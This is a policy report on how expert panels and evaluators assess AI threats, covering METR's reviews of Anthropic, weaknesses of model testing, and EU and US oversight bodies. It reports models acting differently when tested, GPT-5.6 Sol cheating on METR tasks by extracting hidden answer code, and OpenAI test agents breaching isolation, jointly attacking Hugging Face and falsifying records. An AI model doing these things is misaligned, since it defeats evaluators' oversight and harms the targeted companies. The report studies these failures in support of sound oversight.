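Even members with good judgment will give a poor estimate if they don't see important evidence. Before satellites photographed Soviet launch sites, American experts overestimated Soviet missile forces, partly because the Soviet Union hid the sites. An AI panel will usually know who holds the evidence it lacks. The companies that build frontier models have the models, the training records and most of the test results, and could quickly share them with the panel.

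Companies have some good reasons to withhold information from a panel. Details of how a company trains its models could help a rival, and a description of a dangerous ability could help a criminal. But a company may also want to hide a result that would hurt its sales. A panel that receives a page with half the lines blacked out usually can't tell which reason applies.

Even if the panel could read every page, the testing itself could affect the evidence. The missile analysts didn't have this problem, because photographing a launch site doesn't change it. An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and its score depends on how the testers set the tasks and mark the answers.

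### How close outsiders can get

Outsiders can study a company's models at four levels of access, and each leaves some room for error.

| Access | What outsiders see | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The results and arguments a company releases | They miss unreleased models and unwelcome results |
| Company documents | The private evidence behind the company's claims | They can check the reasoning but can't repeat the measurements |
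| Direct testing | The model's performance on their own tasks | They learn little about how the company uses the model or how it behaves outside tests |
| Staff inside the company | Training records, unreleased models and employees' accounts | They may go easy on the company to keep their access, and the public can't check their evidence |

Most of this access is voluntary, although the EU's panel can ask the European Commission to demand information from a company.

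METR, the organisation that measures AI models' time horizons, has worked at several of these levels. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a survey that Anthropic cited. Reviewers can find such faults without access to a model, but a badly argued conclusion may still be true, and they can rarely tell from documents alone whether it is.

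### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers had much deeper access to Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusion that they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

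Outsiders who relied on published evidence had reason to expect less acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer who is very worried about AI, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

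METR's access made only a small difference to the main estimate. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier rate with one of its models. METR's calculation, which included unreleased models, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The access helped more in explaining the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounted for about 80% of it.

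Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

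Most readers can't check any of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but a panel could read the full report of roughly 100 pages in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

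### How testers can miss an ability

Testers may not try hard enough. If a model succeeds at a difficult task in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal group could run it hundreds of times, and might also give the model better tools or clearer instructions. A panel therefore needs to know how many attempts the testers made and what help they gave the model before it treats a failure as reassuring.

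A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. This matters most when the panel wants to know what a model tends to do, because good behaviour in a test the model has recognised may not carry over to ordinary use. Checking whether it does requires comparing the test results with records from real use, which usually only the company has.

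A test can also be too easy. When a model completes even the hardest tasks, testers learn that its ability is above the top of the scale but not how far above. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because testers need to know how long a skilled human would take, which could be months.

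### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of more than 100 software tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a day. It then estimated the length of task the model would complete half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning.

METR (2026) gave three estimates, and the result depended on how it scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task's rules forbade. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

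| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The longest time in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is reasonable for an employer who wants to know how often the model will do a job as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may understate its skill. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with weeks of programming when it had only found a flaw in the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative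 long tasks.

A panel that saw only one of these numbers could be badly misled. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. A score of 270 hours would have been an enormous leap. METR concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. That was sensible, but someone who relies on the trend will be slow to notice a sudden departure from it, which a threat panel would most want to know.

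The cheating was also evidence about the model's tendencies. METR took some comfort from how obvious the misbehaviour was, and from the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents itself. It warned that much less misbehaviour in a future model might mean only that the model had become better at hiding it. Testing before release can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

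OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How tests can exaggerate an ability

A test score can overstate a model's ability. If 30 of 100 questions leaked into the model's training data and it can solve 40% of the other 70, it may score 58% because it memorized the 30 leaked answers. A faulty scoring program may also accept wrong answers. Other faults can lower a score, such as including a task that is impossible to complete honestly.

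Even well-made tasks are often simpler than real work. Companies can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Progress may be slower where people disagree about what makes a good answer. METR's November set included some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

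Hacking tests have a similar weakness. A practice network may have no security staff watching it and no unusual old machines that crash when someone interacts with them. To judge whether hospitals are in danger, a panel needs to know how closely the practice network resembles a hospital's.

In the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, the group with AI was no better at completing the main tasks than the group with only the internet. This shows how difficult it is to infer real-world performance from written tests. The researchers had published their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

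The trial was much less informative than its organisers had hoped. They had chosen the number of participants assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial showed some signs of a modest benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's published report, combines the results of all the tasks and estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each of them in all but one case.

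The trial's design could have made AI look less useful than it is. Participants had only four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so lack of use doesn't easily explain the result. But the design also made the task easier, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and tested the steps separately. A novice working alone would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, so real-world success rates may be even lower than the trial's.

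### Evidence from a real attack

When AI agents break into a real company, nobody can object that the target was unrealistic. After agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

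The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would be scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. A panel would have learned little about the danger from their scores alone, but a lot from the record of what they did.

The investigators' access improved over time. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would make attacking look more common among the agents than it was. On the last visit they received 1,196 records, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board, and they revised their report substantially.

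Even then, the evidence had gaps. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and some of those agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. They also estimated that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. These were small experiments, but they mean a panel can't assume that the logs from such an incident are accurate.

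OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out several questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

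The investigation is strong evidence that AI agents can work together to attack a real company without being told to, but much weaker evidence about how often this will happen. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some running an unusually persistent internal model, and many of those that attacked had impossible tasks. The count of 700 attackers therefore can't be used to estimate how often the AI products people ordinarily use would do the same.

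A panel should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published on Redwood's website, summarises a joint investigation by METR and Redwood, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's own report also drew partly on their work.

### What became of the September pledges

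In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. These evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the people making it, so they might learn of a danger months before a panel that relied on published reports.

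Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that this relationship conflicts with an open letter in which evaluators said they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

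The companies and evaluators also disagreed about who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it could approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

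Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR's November findings about the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that started earlier, but they suggest what such access can reveal.

OpenAI moved more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

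In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

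Some of Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would make it easier to miss a danger than to exaggerate one. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but a warning about something hidden is often the hardest to confirm. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement.

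Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

The evaluators have their own reasons to understate or overstate a threat. Wijk and colleagues said they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their findings. But people who choose to work for AI safety groups are probably more worried about AI than most experts. A panel could address both problems by questioning the evaluators and the company separately and asking each what the other had left out.

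### Why not leave it to the testing institutes?

Some people think governments should leave this work to permanent testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than to panels. A panel's members may meet for a few days a month and read what others have measured, while an institute has full-time engineers and its own computers. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

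An institute can also run the same tests on successive models, so its staff can tell whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a change in the test. When a model cheats, they can fix the task and rerun it the following week. A panel that reports once would have to accept whichever of METR's three numbers seemed most sensible.

These are good reasons to fund an institute before a panel if a government can't afford both. A panel with no reliable measurements can do little more than combine opinions. But the institutes depend largely on companies' cooperation, and they belong to governments that also want AI companies to invest. In 2025 both governments took the word "safety" out of their institute's name. The new names don't show that either institute's results became less reliable, but outsiders may notice if an institute stops testing for a danger that has become politically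 inconvenient.

Measurement also doesn't show what a result means for a particular country. A model that breaks into a practice network in 30% of attempts could be an emergency for a country whose hospitals still use the outdated software on that network, but not for one that replaced it years ago. Hospital engineers know their systems and the police know the criminal gangs, but few of these people work at testing institutes.

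A panel that includes them could also improve the tests. If its hospital engineers said that most wards relied on one ageing patient-records system, the institute could build a copy and measure how often the model broke into it.

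## How a panel's findings reach decisions

Suppose a panel with good members and good evidence concludes there is a 20% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a large hospital within two years. Hospitals are no safer until somebody with money or authority acts on that finding. Most panels publish advice, which officials can ignore. Some also deliver draft laws that legislators can pass. The EU's AI panel can send a formal alert that an authority must answer by a deadline.

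### The warning before September 2001

William Cohen, the US defence secretary, set up the Commission on National Security/21st Century in 1998 to study the dangers of the next 25 years. It is usually called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its chairmen, the former senators Warren Rudman and Gary Hart, who had criticised Team B. In September 1999 its 14 members predicted that hostile states and terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction and some would use them. They wrote that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers".

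Their final report, on 31 January 2001, made 50 recommendations. One was to create a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the federal disaster agency with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. In March, Texas congressman Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency, but Congress did not pass it. In May, President Bush announced that Vice President Cheney would lead a separate review of the country's preparations. According to the 9/11 Commission, Cheney's group was only getting under way when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September.

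The Hart-Rudman Commission correctly warned that terrorists would likely kill many people in the United States within 25 years, though it expected them to use more advanced weapons than hijacked airliners. It has a reputation for having been right and ignored. But an official who read the report in January 2001 had no reason to think that year more dangerous than 2015. If "likely" meant a 70% chance, spread evenly over the 25 years, the chance in any one year was about 5%.

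Ignoring the commission's advice probably made little difference to the September 2001 attacks. Even after the attacks, when hardly anyone in Congress doubted the danger, legislators took until November 2002 to create a Department of Homeland Security, and most of its agencies joined in March 2003. Thornberry's bill could therefore hardly have produced a working agency in time. The commission's plan was more useful after the attacks, because it gave legislators a starting point.

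### Draft laws and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to compare strategies for defending the United States against cyber attacks. It was named after a 1953 exercise in which Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. Four of the 14 commissioners were serving legislators, four were senior officials, and six came from outside the government. Its chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, could introduce the commission's proposals in Congress themselves.

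The commission reported in March 2020 with more than 80 recommendations, and later published draft text for more than 50 laws. It aimed many of them at the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The bill for 2021 included about 25 of the recommendations, among them a new National Cyber Director in the White House. Legislators who agreed with the commission could use the text its staff had already written.

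The figures usually cited for the commission's success come from CSC 2.0, a successor project that its former leaders run at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. In 2024 the project counted about 80% of the original 82 recommendations as implemented or nearly so, but only about 48% as fully implemented. A year later the fully implemented share had fallen to about 35%, which the project blamed partly on cuts at federal cyber agencies. These figures don't measure the share that Congress enacted, because some recommendations never needed a law. The project's leaders may also count generously because they are judging their own recommendations, although they did publish the decline.

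Even a fair count of adopted recommendations would be weak evidence about whether the commission had judged the threat well. Commissioners who are also legislators know which proposals can pass and may leave out the others, so a panel could have all its recommendations adopted because it asked only for what Congress already wanted. The commission's report also gave no probability for a devastating cyber attack, though it opened with a short story about Washington after one.

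### The EU's scientific panel on AI

Article 68 of the EU's 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's detailed rules.

The European Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed 60 experts, the maximum, on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, and 49 of the 60 on the Commission's published list do. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

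During their terms, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees can serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Both organisations agreed in November to assess models inside OpenAI. The rule covers a member's own contracts, but how it applies to an employer's contracts is less clear. The Commission can leave such members off particular tasks, and members must update their public declarations of interest when their circumstances change.

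The selection rules call for varied expertise but, like the UN panel's, not for varied opinions about the danger. Several members, including Yoshua Bengio, have publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Critics who think Team B's conclusions resulted from its membership might reasonably ask how many of these 60 experts think such warnings are exaggerated.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, which the act describes in European Commission's *Article 90*, as the Commission's online guide to the law reproduces it. An alert goes through five steps:

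1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to ask.
2. They must have reason to suspect one of two things. The first is that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole EU. The second is that it meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The alert has to describe the facts and give reasons.
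3. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 of the 60.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can ask for more information first, and the alert does not count as complete until it has that information.
5. The AI Office then either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, on which the EU's member states sit, and takes action.

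The AI Office can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, and require the company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring or misleading it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert may also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

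The AI Office must decide how to respond to an alert, but it may decide to do nothing. It could use nearly all these powers without an alert. An alert mainly adds a deadline and a stronger reason to evaluate a model, since the act names alerts as one of the grounds for doing so. Alerts are most useful when the AI Office has missed a danger or would prefer not to deal with it.

A majority vote avoids the main weakness of strict unanimity, which is that it blocks most justified alerts. Suppose each of the 60 members, judging independently, has a 60% chance of supporting a justified alert and a 40% chance of supporting an unjustified one. The panel would then approve about 93% of justified alerts and only about 4% of unjustified ones. A real panel would do somewhat worse, because its members' judgments are less independent.

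An alert needs a majority of all members, not only of those who vote. If 15 of the 60 members are too busy to reply, an alert needs 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69%. The regulation lets the panel adopt a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This would remove the obstacle, but the panel might then issue an alert that most members had never read.

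Access to evidence is a harder problem. The panel can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company if a third of the panel's 60 members authorise the request. The AI Office can refuse if it gives reasons. If the documents arrive, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see them. The other 57 would have to vote on an alert without reading the most important evidence for it. Some will probably trust the colleagues who read it, and others will vote no because they can't check it themselves.

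Several smaller rules also make alerts less likely. Members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so any work on an alert they start themselves would be unpaid. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, or clearly require anyone to publish the alert, so an official who wanted to avoid a dispute with a company could close one quietly.

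The two-week deadline may also be hard to meet properly. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Two weeks is enough time to decide to ask a company for documents, but very little time to test a new model.

### What the EU panel did in its first six months

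The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, before the panel had played any public part in enforcement. Some were questions to developers about security and outside testing. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of the panel with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and the use of AI to improve AI.

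After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in response. These are good questions because they cover all incidents, not just the ones that became public. A full count could eventually help the panel estimate how often they happen.

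The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Members heard about the first enforcement actions and discussed what their early work should cover, including cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission had not announced any qualified alerts by 25 November. The AI Office may have received one without saying so, but it seems more likely that the panel hadn't sent any. The office already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have learned little from an alert.

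An alert about that incident might also have faced a legal problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from a test, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a broader reading, in which the rules start to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court rejected that reading, the panel could send an alert about a dangerous model only after the company had released it.

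So far the panel has had more effect through advice than through its formal power. It helped shape legally binding questions within days of a meeting. This influence depended on a commissioner who wanted the panel's help, and a later commissioner may not want it.

### The American task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with vice chairs from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Other members include the vice president and the defence secretary. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of its tasks is to reconcile Cabinet factions that disagree fiercely.

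The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The science advisers are to evaluate the risks in three areas:

- cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
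- the control of models and accountability for them.

The charter gives the task force 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if they run from that meeting. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes this as the time allowed for a report on AI risks and the government's responsibilities. The White House hasn't announced a separate deadline for the science advisers. They would have to finish well before February for the task force to use their work, unless the task force extends its term, which the charter allows.

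The science advisers are closer to a threat panel than the task force is, because they have no programme to run. But CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the risk study will be led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser. He will therefore assess dangers that the policies he worked on were supposed to manage. He also knows the industry well, though, and a president who distrusts warnings about AI may be more willing to believe one from him.

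The task force's instructions also leave less room for an alarming answer than for a reassuring one. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* said the charter treats industry as the main vehicle for managing the risks and asks for improvements under existing law. Clayton said that the risk of not being first in AI was high. According to the White House's account of the first meeting, carried by NDTV, members did not discuss any new laws or rules. If the science advisers concluded that companies could not control their models, they would contradict the plan their report is meant to support. A sponsor who wants a calm estimate can distort the result in the same way as one who wants a frightening estimate, though critics of outside panels usually worry about the second kind.

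The task force has still put some pressure on companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will develop a system for companies to warn the government of breaches. If companies use it honestly, the government will have evidence that few outside panels have had.

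Nobody has to act on what the council of science advisers writes. The open-meetings law requires the president to tell Congress how he will respond to the council's public recommendations, but it gives him a year, which is a long time in AI. The law would also allow a response of only two sentences.

### The proposals for Congress

Baird proposes giving Congress its own source of advice, a bipartisan commission that includes the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, AI developers and independent experts. She wants Congress to start it quickly so that a new Congress can act on the commission's first report in spring 2027. She would require government safety reviews and outside reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for the commission.

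The membership she proposes resembles the Solarium Commission's, which helps if the purpose is to pass laws. The Markle Foundation's task force, which she cites as a precedent, produced a plan that federal agencies began to carry out before the 9/11 Commission took it up and Congress made it law. But that plan appeared soon after an attack that had already convinced nearly everyone, whereas in October 2026 the president was still rejecting new regulation of AI.

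In November the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argued for a committee of legislators from both chambers. The committee would have a narrower subject, the danger from AI systems that do AI research. Baird is a senior fellow at the same think tank, so the two proposals are more like different responses to the same frustration with Congress than rival positions.

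A joint committee's members are legislators, so it doesn't need to persuade them to read its report. But most members would depend on witnesses for technical evidence, and they would hear mainly from people who had asked to testify or whom party leaders' staff had chosen. Such committees can also fail for political reasons. In 2011 Congress guaranteed a joint select committee on the budget deficit an up-or-down vote on its proposals in both chambers. The committee's six Republicans and six Democrats couldn't agree on any proposals, even though failure would trigger about $1.2 trillion in automatic spending cuts.

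Congress could have a commission of experts estimate how likely automated AI research is to cause serious harm by a given date, and have the joint committee decide what to do about it. As proposed, though, both bodies might recommend remedies without producing a new estimate of the danger.

### Should a panel propose remedies?

One argument for having a panel only estimate the threat comes from the Rumsfeld Commission. Congress didn't ask the commission how to respond to missiles, so Garwin could sign the same findings as colleagues who wanted a missile defence he thought would fail. If the commission had needed to agree on a response, he might have refused to sign, or his colleagues might have softened the findings to keep him.

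Recommending a remedy also gives members a reason to adjust the estimate. The Gaither Committee could hardly have justified its expensive programme if it had stressed how weak its evidence was. An AI panel that wants a new testing agency would have the same difficulty. A company employee on the panel who dislikes the agency might argue for a low probability, and colleagues who want it might argue for a high one, while all of them would appear to be discussing the evidence.

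Panel members may know much less about remedies than about dangers. A biologist who can judge whether a model helps someone make a virus may not know what a licensing law would cost small companies.

The best argument for having panels advise on remedies is that a warning without one is easy to put aside. A minister who hears that hospitals face a 20% chance of a serious attack will ask what she can do, and if the panel doesn't know, she will turn to a problem she can do something about. Someone else may also supply the remedy, as supporters of missile defence did after the Rumsfeld Commission reported. Panel members who understand the danger can at least warn her that a popular measure won't work.

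Any estimate also assumes something about the precautions people will take, and members who have thought hard about remedies will probably make better assumptions.

The historical cases don't settle the matter. The Hart-Rudman Commission recommended remedies, and one soon became a bill, but Congress did nothing before the September 11 attacks. The Solarium Commission did much better, but its members included legislators, and its staff kept working on the proposals. Its success shows that draft laws help when someone in Congress is already committed to them. The Killian panel supported better intelligence, including the U-2, and that remedy made later estimates more accurate. A panel can nearly always recommend ways to get missing evidence without tempting its members to exaggerate.

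A panel could also estimate the effects of several remedies without choosing between them. It might write that the chance of a serious attack on hospitals is 20% if nothing changes, 12% if hospitals replace their oldest systems, and 15% if AI companies check the identity of customers who use their strongest hacking tools. The minister could then compare these effects with the costs of the remedies. The UN panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" seems to allow this. Members would still have opinions about the remedies, but would have to express them as claims that others could later check.

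If the sponsor insists on recommendations, the panel can publish its estimate first and write the recommendations afterwards. A member who wanted to raise the estimate to support a remedy would then have to do so before knowing which remedy the panel would choose. The EU's rules only partly separate these steps. If the AI Office acts on an alert, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures, and the regulation does not bar the members who prepared the alert from filling that role. They would know the evidence best, but they might find it hard to admit that the alert had been wrong.

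### When an alarm has automatic consequences

Supporters of stronger panels sometimes want a panel's warning to trigger action automatically, so that officials can't ignore it. An automatic trigger would have helped Hart and Rudman, but it gives every member a reason to think about the resulting action when estimating the danger.

Suppose a law requires a company to withdraw a model if a panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe reaches 10%. The five members' honest estimates are 4, 7, 9, 12 and 20%, so the median is 9% and the model stays on the market. If the member who believes 9% thinks the model should be withdrawn anyway, she can write 11% and force the withdrawal. If she instead believed 11% but thought withdrawal would be a disaster for hospitals that rely on the model, she could write 9% and keep it on the market. In either case, nobody would notice a change of two points,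 and she could tell herself that the evidence was uncertain.

The World Health Organization has faced both kinds of pressure. Before it declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, several governments, including Britain and Japan, urged it not to do so on the basis of spread alone. Its definition of a pandemic depended on how far the virus had spread, not how severe the illness was. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance, and the strain proved mild for most people. Critics accused the organisation of exaggerating the danger to help vaccine companies, although an independent review in 2011 found no evidence of that.

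In January 2020 the World Health Organization asked a committee of experts whether the new coronavirus in China was an international emergency. The committee was divided on 23 January, and several members thought it was too early to declare one because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature". The committee recommended a declaration a week later, when confirmed cases had risen more than tenfold. Some of the hesitant members might have supported a lesser warning if the rules had allowed one.

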